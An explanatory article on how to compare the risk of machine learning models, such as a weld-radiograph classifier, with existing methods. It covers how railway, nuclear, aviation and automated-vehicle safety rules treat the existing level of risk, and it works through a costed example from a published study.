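# Comparing the risk of machine learning models with existing methods in safety-critical engineering

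## What is compared when a learned model is proposed for a safety-critical task?

Engineers are considering machine learning models for work that people, design formulas and conventional computer systems already do in industries where a mistake can kill. For each proposal, they need to compare the model's risk with that of the existing method. Weld inspection is a typical case. Welds hold together bridges, pipelines, pressure vessels and offshore platforms, and a small flaw in one can grow until the structure fails. Builders therefore X-ray a proportion of their welds, and an inspector may spend minutes on each image (a radiograph), looking for cracks, pores and missing weld metal. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, could process the same radiographs almost as fast as they arrive.

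Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, used costs and probabilities to work through the choice between a learned model and existing methods, and they included the risk of current practice. Inspectors tire, and their readings are not always consistent. A classifier's miss rate therefore has to be compared with the inspector's. If a classifier misses 2 cracked welds in every 100, it is better than an inspector who misses 5 and worse than one who misses 1, but only if both face equally difficult welds and their other mistakes do equal damage.

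### The basic terms

A system is safety-critical when its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. Aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors are the standard examples in the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The existing method is whatever does the task now, whether a person, a formula, a procedure or a conventional computer system. A learned model's behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules written by an engineer. The weld classifier is a neural network that its developers fitted to correctly labelled radiographs.

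A hazard, such as a crack in a pressure vessel, is "a potential source of harm", as defined by Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS). Severity is how bad the harm would be. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts severity into categories. The top category, "catastrophic", covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss above $10 million, according to slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association. One death and a hundred deaths both fall into this category, so a comparison that has to add up harms needs numbers as well as categories.

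Risk here means expected harm. The analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds the products. Official definitions are often looser (OPSS and the National Academies both describe risk as some function of likelihood and severity), but the sum lets the analyst rank two options on one scale.

Exposure is the amount of use over which failures are counted, in units such as miles, hours, flights or welds. The National Academies give the 2022 fatality risk of commercial jets as 0.11 per million sectors, where a sector is one flight from take-off to landing. At that rate, a person could fly once a day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Counts without exposure can easily mislead. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) compares hundreds of thousands of road deaths a year with tens of deaths in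 commercial aircraft to show how differently the public judges the two. The counts are adequate for that purpose, but they cannot show how much safer a given journey is by air, because people drive far more than they fly.

### Chance, and not knowing the rate

Harm is uncertain for two separate reasons, and the comparison needs to account for both. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a lecture from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses a safety relief valve as its example. How many times a particular valve will open before it fails is a matter of chance (aleatory uncertainty). The valve's true failure rate is fixed, but the engineers do not know it exactly (epistemic uncertainty). Tests can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

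If a method misses a fraction *f* of defective welds, the number it misses among *m* defective welds follows a binomial distribution. When *f* is uncertain, the analyst averages the binomial distributions for its possible values, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. For example, if the miss rate is known to be 2%, the operator should expect 20 misses among 1,000 defective welds and would be unlucky to get more than 30. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, the expected number is still 20, but the actual count will probably be near 10 or near 30. Inspecting more welds evens out chance variation but not the error in the rate, which affects every weld.

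Those two cases have the same expected harm, but Varshney and Alemzadeh would not treat them as equally safe, because they define safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. They acknowledge that some decision theorists would express all uncertainty as probability. The nuclear lecture does roughly that by describing an unknown failure rate with a distribution of the analyst's degrees of belief. The disagreement matters most for a new model with no service history, where there is little to base such a distribution on. Under either view, the comparison needs an error rate for each side and a statement of how far off that rate might be.

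The distinction also helps a decision maker choose what to do next. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses the example of a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. If nobody knows the false alarm rate, research before the decision may be worthwhile. If the rate is known and the remaining uncertainty comes from chance, the main remedy is a better detector or a second, independent one. More research can also increase the uncertainty by revealing something everyone had overlooked. In the weld case, running the classifier on another thousand radiographs would make the estimate of its miss rate more precise but would not lower the rate itself.

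Whether something counts as chance or as a fact not yet measured depends partly on the question. The nuclear lecture mentions crack growth in welds, which depends on the copper content of the metal and the shape of the flaw. These conditions are a matter of chance for a randomly chosen weld, but for a particular weld they are facts that someone could in principle measure.

### Risk comes from the decision

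Di Francesco and colleagues point out that an unreliable model poses no risk beyond the money spent developing it if nobody uses its outputs. Model risk is the expected harm from using a model's outputs, including wrong ones, in a given decision. The same classifier, with the same error rates, can therefore pose different risks depending on how its outputs are used. If welds labelled "no anomaly" go straight into service, a miss can lead to a rupture. If welds labelled "crack" go for repair, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary repair, but if the label only prompts an inspection, a false alarm wastes some of the inspector's time.

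An inspector's reading of a radiograph can have consequences beyond the weld it shows. Under the British pipework standard that Di Francesco and colleagues cite, anomalies in a random sample of radiographs trigger further testing. A missed crack in that sample therefore leaves the cracked weld in service and prevents the extra tests that might have found others. Comparing the classifier's accuracy with the inspector's image by image leaves out these consequences.

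The comparison has to be between whole systems doing the same task over the same period, including the people, safeguards and fallbacks in each. The National Academies observe that a human controller can lose track of a situation or take the wrong action, and that even a passenger can accidentally block a sensor. An inspector may also do useful things outside the job description, such as noticing that one welder's work has got worse, and a replacement that only sorts images would not do them.

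Defining "the same task" takes care when the new method is much faster. Standards for storage tanks require radiographs of anything from 1% to 100% of welds, depending on the type of weld, the thickness and the strength of the steel. An operator with a fast classifier might choose to radiograph more welds. The fair unit is then harm per tank over some years of service, since harm per radiograph would miss the main benefit, which is that more welds are checked. The period also matters because, as Di Francesco and colleagues note, a model's performance can degrade as operating conditions drift away from its training data.

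### Four kinds of existing method, and the records they leave

Human judgement is the most familiar kind of existing method, and records of its errors are incomplete. Accidents lead to reports, but a missed crack in a weld usually leaves no record until the weld fails or somebody looks again, so the errors that matter most are the hardest to count. Inspectors' performance also varies with the size of the defect and the working conditions, and a certificate of competence does not measure an inspector's error rate on an ordinary working day.

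A design formula or code tells an engineer how thick to make a beam or how much load to assume, but there is little record of how well it works. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* describes structural design as heavily codified, with little feedback about how structures perform, and the real stresses in them are rarely known. Codes deal with uncertainty largely through partial factors, which raise the loads and lower the strengths that the designer assumes. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues, sets out this method for the European design standards. The failure rates that codes aim for come mostly from calculation. Those in *Target Reliability*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), rest on cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures, though the committee describes them as compatible with statistical observations. The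 course notes *Reliability Requirements* rightly treat such a risk figure as a property of the analysis and its assumptions, rather than a fixed property of the structure. A learned model's measured error rate is therefore a different kind of number from a code's calculated failure probability.

Engineers of conventional software keep a file of evidence about how they built and checked it. The National Academies list the usual techniques: analyzing the code with and without running it, model checking (an exhaustive search of a system's possible states for violations of a stated property), and tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. This evidence can give good reason to believe that the program meets its specification. But it doesn't include a count of failures in use, and a program that meets its specification can still fail in a situation that the specification's writers never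 considered.

Physical safeguards, such as fuses, relief valves, standby pumps and emergency generators, often have the best records because operators test them and log the results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's lecture includes these industry-wide estimates for 2015. The last column was calculated by division.

| Component | Failures | Exposure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive valves | 3 | 713 trials | 4.2 per 1,000 trials |
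| Emergency diesel generators | 214 | 75,452 trials | 2.8 per 1,000 trials |
| Diesel generators for a station blackout | 12 | 419 trials | 29 per 1,000 trials |
| Normally running pumps | 225 | 59,582,350 hours | 3.8 per million hours |
| Standby pumps, first hour of operation | 48 | 437,647 hours | 110 per million hours |

A standby pump in its first hour fails at about 29 times the hourly rate of a pump that normally runs, so using the wrong row of this record would give a badly wrong baseline for a safeguard that sits idle until an emergency. Some rows also rest on very few failures. The explosive valves failed three times in 713 trials, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 12 failures per 1,000 trials, compared with about 2.5 to 3.2 for the ordinary emergency generators. According to the lecture, combining data from many plants gives more confidence about the whole population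 but not necessarily about the one plant under study, and the same must be true of data combined from many inspectors.

### The options

An operator considering a learned model has at least four options: keep the existing method, replace it with the model, combine the two, or improve the existing method without machine learning. Proposals to adopt a model tend to reduce these to a yes-or-no question.

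Di Francesco and colleagues compare the first three. Their combined arrangement sends a weld to the inspector when the classifier labels it as having cracking or a lack of penetration, the two more dangerous defects. No single arrangement is cheapest for both sound and defective welds. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe another way to combine model and person, called the reject option, in which a person decides when the model's confidence is too low for it to return an answer. This works for radiographs because they can wait, but a system that must act within milliseconds has no time to consult a person. For such systems, Varshney and Alemzadeh see room only for mechanisms like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops operation in an orderly way.

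Improvements that don't involve machine learning are easy to overlook, perhaps because no vendor promotes them. Varshney and Alemzadeh's survey of general safety strategies includes larger safety margins, audits and training, and removing the hazard altogether. The American military standard has a similar order of preference. According to AcqNotes' *System Safety*, a guide for defence procurement staff, the standard makes eliminating the hazard the first goal and requires an estimate of how much each alternative would reduce the risk. For welds, the alternatives might include a second reader, shorter shifts, or a design with fewer welds. If a second reader would catch most of what the first one misses, a classifier should be compared with two readers, because outperforming a single tired inspector doesn't show that it is the better option.

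### Two ways to get the comparison wrong

It is a mistake to judge a model against perfection instead of against the existing method. The National Academies state that perception systems built with machine learning "will never be perfect", and that designers must allow for this. In the same report, they also state that no system is perfectly safe. A rule of zero errors would disqualify the inspector as well as the classifier. Rejecting a model that would actually miss fewer cracks leaves more cracks in service, so rejection is not automatically the cautious choice. Acceptance criteria in law and standards address the separate question of how much risk a new system may carry.

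The opposite mistake is to include the existing method but describe it in a way that is flattering or out of date. It is flattering to assume that every inspector is rested and follows the procedure. Di Francesco and colleagues go further and assume an inspector who never errs, which they call unrealistic but chose deliberately as the hardest benchmark for the model. The assumption is fair for a stress test, but in a real decision it would bias the result towards manual reading, because it leaves out the cost of the cracks that a real inspector misses. It also makes their combined arrangement look better than it is, because the same faultless inspector checks the suspect welds.

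When practice has improved, an old baseline makes the existing method look worse than it now is, and a new model gets credit for progress that has already happened. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* compiles failure data for American nuclear plants and treats continual updating as necessary to keep risk models current. Earlier editions typically used data from 1998 onwards. The 2020 update used the most recent 15 years because the industry's performance had kept improving, according to the laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* page. But a shorter period leaves fewer failures from which to estimate the rate, so the analysts had to choose one that was recent but still held enough data.

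## What weight do safety law and standards give to the existing level of risk?

An out-of-date baseline matters more under some rules than others, because law and standards use the existing level of risk in different ways. French railway rules require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. British health and safety law treats the existing level of risk as one consideration among several. The US nuclear regulator limits how far a change may raise a plant's risk, and aircraft certification uses a fixed failure rate regardless of what the new equipment replaces. The same learned model can therefore be acceptable under one rule but not another.

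### At least as safe as the system it replaces

The French rule is GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* (overall at least as good). The 1999 edition of the European railway standard EN 50126 gives the rule in English, requiring a new guided transport system, such as a metro, to offer "a level of risk globally at least as good as" that of any equivalent existing system. Because the rule compares overall risk, a driverless metro may have more accidents at the doors than a line with drivers if a reduction in collisions makes up for them. In 2021 France extended the same idea to automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles on fixed routes.

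*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013, amended 2015) governs changes to railways across the EU. Whoever proposes a change, usually a train operator, track owner or manufacturer, first decides whether it is significant. The criteria include the worst credible result of a failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, and how hard it would be to monitor or reverse. Using a learned model for a safety task would probably count as significant on novelty alone. The proposer of a significant change must then show that the risk from each hazard is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly.

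The similar system is called a reference system, defined as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". It has to meet four conditions:

- It has already shown an acceptable level of safety in use, and would still qualify for approval today in the country concerned.
- Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- Its operational conditions are similar.
- Its environmental conditions are similar.

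The reference system must still qualify for approval, which guards against an outdated baseline. Old signalling equipment may lawfully stay in service for decades, but a proposer cannot use it as the reference if the authorities would refuse to approve it now. The reference system's level of safety must also be acceptable, and the fact that the system exists and people have got used to its accidents is not enough. GAMAB, as worded in the 1999 standard, has no such condition.

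If the new system matches a valid reference, the proposer can treat the risks that the reference covers as acceptable and take the safety requirements from the reference's safety analyses or accident records. If the new system differs, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe as the reference or add safety measures.

Similarity is the hardest criterion for a learned model to meet. A model that detects obstacles on the track does part of a train driver's job, but with cameras and software instead of eyes and a brake handle. The regulation's description of a system includes human elements, so a train with a driver could in principle serve as the reference. The proposer would still need evidence of how safely drivers do this task, and railways, like weld inspectors' employers, have better records of accidents than of missed hazards.

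### Which human driver?

Rules for automated vehicles take human driving as the baseline, but they differ on whose driving they mean. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry concluded that licensing automated systems was justifiable only if they promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". It called this a positive balance of risks, which engineers now usually call a positive risk balance. The technical report ISO/TR 4804, replaced in 2025 by the specification ISO/TS 5083, included the expectation that automated vehicles would crash less on average than human drivers. Unlike GAMAB, which accepts equal safety, a positive risk balance requires some improvement, but the German commission did not say how much.

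An average over all human driving includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or reckless. Suppose that human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion miles, and that these drivers cause 4 of those deaths in 5% of the miles. The other drivers cause 6 deaths in 950 million miles, or about 6.3 per billion. An automated vehicle that causes 8 deaths per billion miles would then be safer than the human average but more dangerous than drivers who are not drunk, exhausted or reckless.

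Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the higher bar. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles that aims for authorised vehicles to achieve a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make road safety in Great Britain better than it would otherwise be. A fleet of very careful automated taxis might meet the first aim but not the second, if it drew enough passengers away from trains to increase road deaths. In 2025 the government said it intended to have the full regime working in the second half of 2027.

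The standard of the careful and competent driver is much the same as the one juries use in British criminal law to decide whether someone drove dangerously. It works well for judging a particular manoeuvre after the event, but it does not supply a crash rate. No register records which drivers were being careful and competent on which miles, so an engineer has to construct the baseline from assumptions.

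The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles use a benchmark closer to the average. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to show that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk. Its original wording defines this as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations, so a system with equal risk would pass. The comparison must also stay within the operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, times of day) for which the manufacturer designed the system. For example, the maker of a slow shuttle for a business park cannot count avoiding motorway dangers as a safety benefit.

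The Commission amended these rules in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The main practical change is that manufacturers may now sell approved automated valet parking systems in unlimited numbers, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The amendment's recitals, reproduced by the Norwegian legal database Europalov, also mention a need to adapt several definitions to the United Nations' work on the same subject. The 2022 definition of unreasonable risk may therefore have changed and is worth checking against the consolidated text.

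The UN's rules on automated driving also use a better-than-average driver as the benchmark. In June 2026, the UN's forum of national vehicle regulators voted for two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They cover systems that let the driver stop watching the road in at least some conditions, and all more automated systems (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The January 2026 draft required a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Some accounts of the final vote, including UN News (2026), mention only a "competent" driver, which describes a weaker standard because a competent driver can be careless.

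Manufacturers can largely choose how to prove the point. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters relied more on safety management, a safety case (a structured argument with its evidence) and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with a pass mark. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept for comparison. It lets manufacturers use crash data from a population of drivers, a model of how a good driver behaves, or both. They must explain their choice, and no approach is presumed better than the others. This is sensible while there is no agreed measure, but two manufacturers could satisfy the same rule with different baselines.

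Systems may not depend on learning that changes their own behaviour in real time, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Bennett Jones. This provision makes the comparison easier to interpret because the model on the road is the one the manufacturer tested, at least until the next update.

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The legal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Otherwise it takes effect on adoption, at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that it would take effect in roughly a month. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a separate treaty and binds nobody until countries write it into their own law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*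 (2026), by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each signatory begins its own national process and may decline if it gives written reasons.

### Reducing risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British law does not let a developer stop reducing risk once a new system is as safe as the old one, as a parity rule would. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 obliges employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually express as ALARP, as low as reasonably practicable. The courts' interpretation of the phrase dates from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Coal Board argued that shoring up all its roadways was impracticable. Lord Justice Asquith described a computation in which "the quantum of risk is placed on one scale" and the sacrifice needed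 to avert it, in money, time or trouble, is placed on the other. The employer has to show that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the Coal Board lost because it had not done so.

ALARP can require a safety measure that costs more than its estimated benefit, because a measure can be rejected only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend a measure only if its benefit exceeded its cost. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the law, has never set a general figure for how far the cost can exceed the benefit. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested that the cost could reasonably reach three times the benefit for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested twice the benefit where the risk was low and ten times where it was high.

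HSE adds outer limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers in all but exceptional circumstances, and it uses 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It calls a risk below about 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable and would not usually press for further reduction. These limits are HSE's guidance on how to regulate. The legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies at every level of risk, and a risk between the limits is not automatically ALARP.

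In the ALARP test, the existing method is often evidence of good practice, which HSE expects an operator to match as a minimum. A proposal to replace a well-established precaution with something cheaper and less protective therefore starts at a disadvantage. The existing method is also one of the options to cost, as when Di Francesco and colleagues apply the test to the choice between a weld classifier and manual inspection. But matching the existing method is not enough to meet the duty. If a learned model misses half as many cracks as the inspector, and a cheap second check would halve the misses again, the operator has to add the check.

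The same reasoning can count against an operator who changes nothing. Once a learned model is available, affordable and demonstrably safer, adopting it may become a reasonably practicable measure. GAMAB does not create a similar reason to change, because it applies only when somebody proposes a new system.

### Limits on an increase

Some regulators let risk rise a little. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174 deals with plant owners who want to change something on which their licence depends, such as how often they test a pump. The main measure is core damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents serious enough to damage the reactor core per year of operation. Where a change raises this figure, the guide requires the increase to be small, and it sets out what small means:

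| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Normal treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Eligible, unless the plant's total appears to be considerably above 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Eligible only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Not normally considered |

A plant at 3 in 100,000 could therefore propose a change that added 5 in a million, because the new total would be 3.5 in 100,000, but a plant already at 2 in 10,000 could not propose the same increase. An eligible change still needs approval, and the owner must also preserve defence in depth (several independent layers of protection), keep adequate safety margins, comply with the other regulations, and monitor the effects afterwards. The guide sets similar limits, ten times stricter, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early.

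If the existing plant is dangerous, GAMAB makes approval easier because the new system has little to beat, whereas the nuclear guide makes it harder because it permits a smaller increase in risk. The nuclear approach seems better suited to a site that already carries a lot of risk, but a series of small increases can add up to a large one, so reviewers look at the cumulative effect of earlier changes. A strict parity rule prevents this accumulation, but it also blocks a change that saves a great deal of money for a tiny increase in risk, even though the owner could spend the savings on safety elsewhere.

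### Targets that do not depend on the existing method

The best-known fixed target comes from aviation. European certification rules for large aircraft require any catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board, to be "extremely improbable". The accompanying guidance interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The rules also forbid any single failure from having a catastrophic result, however unlikely that failure is. A designer therefore could not rely on one learned model, without a safeguard against its errors, for a function whose loss would bring down the aircraft.

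Equipment must meet a target of no more than one fatal failure in a billion hours regardless of what it replaces, though nobody certifies pilots to that target. If a pilot performing a task makes a fatal mistake once in 10 million hours, a learned model that did so once in 100 million hours would be ten times safer but would still miss the target by a factor of ten.

However, the one-in-a-billion figure was derived from the accident record of earlier aircraft. According to the European guidance, past experience showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and about a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so the limit for all systems together was one in 10 million flight hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided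 the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion flight hours for each.

Minimum endogenous mortality, a German criterion described in EN 50126, starts from the lowest death rate of any age group in developed countries, that of children between 5 and 15. The standard gives this rate as 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system must not add noticeably to it. The criterion assumes that a person is exposed to about 20 such systems, so each may add at most 1 in 100,000 a year to an individual's risk of death. Deaths in this age group have since become rarer in much of Europe, so a fresh calculation would give a stricter limit.

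In addition to its reference systems, the EU railway regulation sets fixed targets for technical systems whose failure could lead directly to an accident. If the accident would typically involve many people and several deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is demonstrably no more than one in a billion operating hours. The figure is one in 10 million for an accident that would typically affect very few people and kill at least one. The regulation's definition of a technical system excludes human operators and their actions, so replacing a lookout with a camera and a learned model would bring the task under a numerical target that had not applied to the lookout.

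These figures are only part of what the European Commission requires for a learned model. The proposer must also control systematic failures, which recur under a particular combination of inputs or conditions, by following recognised standards appropriate to the target. Most of a learned model's errors are systematic. A model that fails to detect a person in a grey coat at dusk will probably fail again in the same conditions. The long-established standards for conventional railway software were written for programs whose behaviour somebody can specify and check line by line, which is difficult with a neural network.

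The existing level of safety can justify a stricter or looser railway target. A member state may demand a stricter target, through a notified national rule, if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. A proposer may use a looser target for a specific hazard after demonstrating that the existing level of safety will still be maintained.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and to make sure that the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". It sets no figure for acceptable risk and does not require providers to compare the remaining risk with the risk of what the system replaces. A provider could offer evidence that an existing method fails more often, but would have to argue that it is relevant. High-risk systems include safety components in the management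 of road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. Cars, trains and aircraft remain largely under their own legislation. The Act is in force, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

### One proposal under each rule

An invented example shows how much these rules differ. A railway has 200 level crossings, each open for 5,000 hours a year, for a total of one million crossing-hours a year. An attendant at each crossing watches for people and vehicles stuck on the track and signals trains to stop. Obstructions that the attendants miss cause an average of 0.20 deaths a year across the network, or one every five years. The railway wants to replace the attendants with cameras and a learned model, which would save £20 million a year. Its engineers estimate that there would be an average of 0.22 deaths a year with the model, with one death in each accident. They also estimate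 that the person who uses the crossings most would have a 4 in a million risk of being killed each year.

A radar at every crossing, independent of the cameras, would halve deaths to 0.11 a year and cost £300,000 a year in total. The railway values preventing one death at £2 million.

Under GAMAB the model fails, because 0.22 is more than 0.20. It would fail a positive risk balance for the same reason.

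Under ALARP, the risk to the most exposed user lies between HSE's limits for the public, so the outcome depends on what else is reasonably practicable. The radar would prevent 0.11 deaths a year, worth £220,000, at a cost of £300,000. Although it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the railway has to install it because the cost is only about 1.4 times the benefit, below even the factor of two that HSE once suggested for low risks to the public. The railway does not have to keep the attendants as well, because they would cost £20 million a year, about 90 times the £220,000 benefit if they prevented every remaining death. The model is therefore acceptable only if the radar is installed.

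The American nuclear guide doesn't apply to level crossings, but a regulator could use the same structure for them. Suppose the regulator sets a guideline of one death a year for the whole network and, keeping the guide's proportions, allows an increase of up to 0.1 deaths a year as long as the total stays below one. The model adds 0.02 deaths a year and brings the total to 0.22, so the regulator could accept it without the radar.

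The fixed targets give conflicting results for the model. A rate of 0.22 deaths per million crossing-hours implies at least 2.2 failures per 10 million hours, more than double the railway target for accidents that typically kill one person. If the most credible accident were the derailment of a full train, the target would be 100 times stricter. But the most exposed user's risk of 4 in a million a year is well within the limit of 10 in a million derived from minimum endogenous mortality.

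| Rule | Limit | Model's figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | 0.20 deaths a year | 0.22 | Refuse |
| ALARP | No further measure without gross disproportion | Radar costs 1.4 times its benefit | Accept with radar |
| Limit on increase | 0.10 more deaths a year, total below 1 | 0.02 more, total 0.22 | Accept |
| EU railway design target | 1 failure in 10 million hours | At least 2.2 | Refuse |
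| Minimum endogenous mortality | 10 in a million a year | 4 in a million | Accept |

With the radar, the model passes every test in the table except the railway target, which it misses by a tenth even if every failure is fatal (1.1 failures in 10 million hours). The railway might be able to justify a looser target, as the provision allows, by showing that deaths would fall from 0.20 to 0.11 a year and the existing level of safety would be more than maintained. The baseline would then decide the outcome, even though the rule appears not to depend on it.

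Suppose someone re-examines the attendants' record and puts their true figure at 0.25 deaths a year. The model without the radar would then pass under GAMAB, but the ALARP calculation for the radar and the model's results against both fixed limits would stay the same. The GAMAB result changes because of a difference of one death in 20 years, which the railway could not reliably detect in a decade of its own accident records.

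The choice of rule can matter as much as the estimates, and the EU railway regulation leaves much of that choice to the proposer. The independent assessor must check that the proposer has applied the chosen route properly, but "shall refrain from imposing" a different one. A railway with mediocre attendants could benefit from choosing them as the reference system, because they would be easier to match. The main obstacle would be the requirement that a reference system itself be acceptably safe, and an assessor would need to examine the evidence for that closely.

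## How is such a comparison calculated?

The death rates in the level-crossing example were invented. A real operator has to calculate such figures from test results, costs and the mix of cases the system will handle. Di Francesco and colleagues do this for weld radiographs, and their study is small enough to check with a calculator.

The three arrangements are manual reading, full automation and the hybrid already described. Under full automation, the operator repairs whatever defect the classifier reports. In the hybrid, the inspector sees only the welds that the classifier labels as cracked or as lacking penetration (the weld metal does not fill the joint to its full depth). The classifier's other two labels are porosity (gas pores in the metal) and no anomaly.

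### The formula

Call the true state of a weld *s*, the classifier's output *o*, and the operator's response to that output *d*(*o*). The model risk is then

R = Σₛ P(*s*) × Σₒ P(*o* | *s*) × C(*d*(*o*), *s*)

P(*s*) is the share of welds in each state, P(*o* | *s*) is the probability of each output for a weld in that state, and C is the cost of the response given the true state. The inner sum gives the expected cost for a weld in one state, and the outer sum averages this over all states. The paper's general version uses integrals for continuous outputs and allows any kind of harm in place of money, with benefits counted as negative harm. The operator calculates R for each arrangement and chooses the one with the lowest R.

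P(*o* | *s*) comes from tests of the classifier, and the costs come from engineers and accountants. P(*s*) depends on the project, because better welding contractors leave fewer defects.

Di Francesco and colleagues first draw a decision diagram, also called an influence diagram. Circles stand for uncertain quantities, rectangles for decisions, diamonds for costs, and arrows for dependencies between them. Di Francesco (2025), in *Risk management in the era of data-centric engineering*, argues that connecting calculations to decisions in this way makes them easier for regulators and auditors to evaluate. To draw the diagram in the weld study, the analyst has to specify what happens after each label, which determines the costs.

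### The costs

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Inspector reads one radiograph | £350 |
| Repair of a crack | £1,000 |
| Repair of lack of penetration | £3,000 |
| Repair of porosity | £500 |
| Failure from unrepaired lack of penetration | £97,500 on average |
| Failure from an unrepaired crack | £48,750 on average |
| Failure from unrepaired porosity | £9,750 on average |

The last three rows are calculated from a probability distribution for the cost of a failure. About three quarters of failures are minor, such as leaks, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as ruptures, and cost £240,000 on average. The mean is therefore 0.75 × £50,000 + 0.25 × £240,000 = £97,500. Di Francesco and colleagues charge the full amount for lack of penetration, half for a crack and a tenth for porosity.

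Under full automation, a false alarm on a sound weld leads to an unnecessary repair. If the classifier reports the wrong defect, the repairers find the right one and the operator pays for both repairs. A defective weld labelled "no anomaly" goes into service and fails. In the hybrid, the inspector charges £350 to check each weld labelled as cracked or lacking penetration, and always gives the right answer. A weld labelled as porous goes straight for repair. The calculation leaves out the cost of developing and running the classifier, so it slightly understates the cost of both arrangements that use the classifier.

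### Error rates from 246 images

The classifier is a convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used for images. Perri, Spagnolo and colleagues, in *Welding defects classification through a Convolutional Neural Network*, introduced the underlying collection of 24,407 labelled images and reported 99.5% accuracy for their own network. Di Francesco and colleagues trained a different network and tested it on 246 images, of which it classified 231 correctly (94%). A table of true states against outputs, called a confusion matrix, shows where the errors fell:

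| True state | Images tested | Labelled no anomaly | Labelled cracking | Labelled porosity | Labelled lack of penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 77 | 72 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Cracking | 64 | 2 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Porosity | 45 | 7 | 0 | 37 | 1 |
| Lack of penetration | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The classifier missed 2 of the 64 cracks, or 3.1%, but a rate based on two misses is very uncertain. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore treat each row as a sample from unknown probabilities and use Bayes' rule to combine its counts with a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst believed before the test. Their prior is a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary image to each of the row's four label counts. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is also a Dirichlet distribution. Its mean for any label is the label's count plus one,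 divided by the row total plus four, so the expected miss rate for cracks is 3/68, or 4.4%.

The expected cost of a cracked weld under full automation follows directly:

| Label given to a cracked weld | Probability | Cost | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 3/68 | £48,750 | £2,151 |
| Cracking | 63/68 | £1,000 | £926 |
| Porosity | 1/68 | £1,500 | £22 |
| Lack of penetration | 1/68 | £4,000 | £59 |
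| Total | | | £3,158 |

The paper gives £3,156 because it uses random samples from the posterior instead of the exact mean. More than two thirds of the cost comes from a label that the classifier gives to fewer than 5% of cracked welds.

This total depends only on the means of the error rates because the cost is a weighted sum of the probabilities. The uncertainty around those means matters later, when engineers decide whether to test further.

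### The result

These are the expected costs per radiograph in the paper, rounded to the nearest pound:

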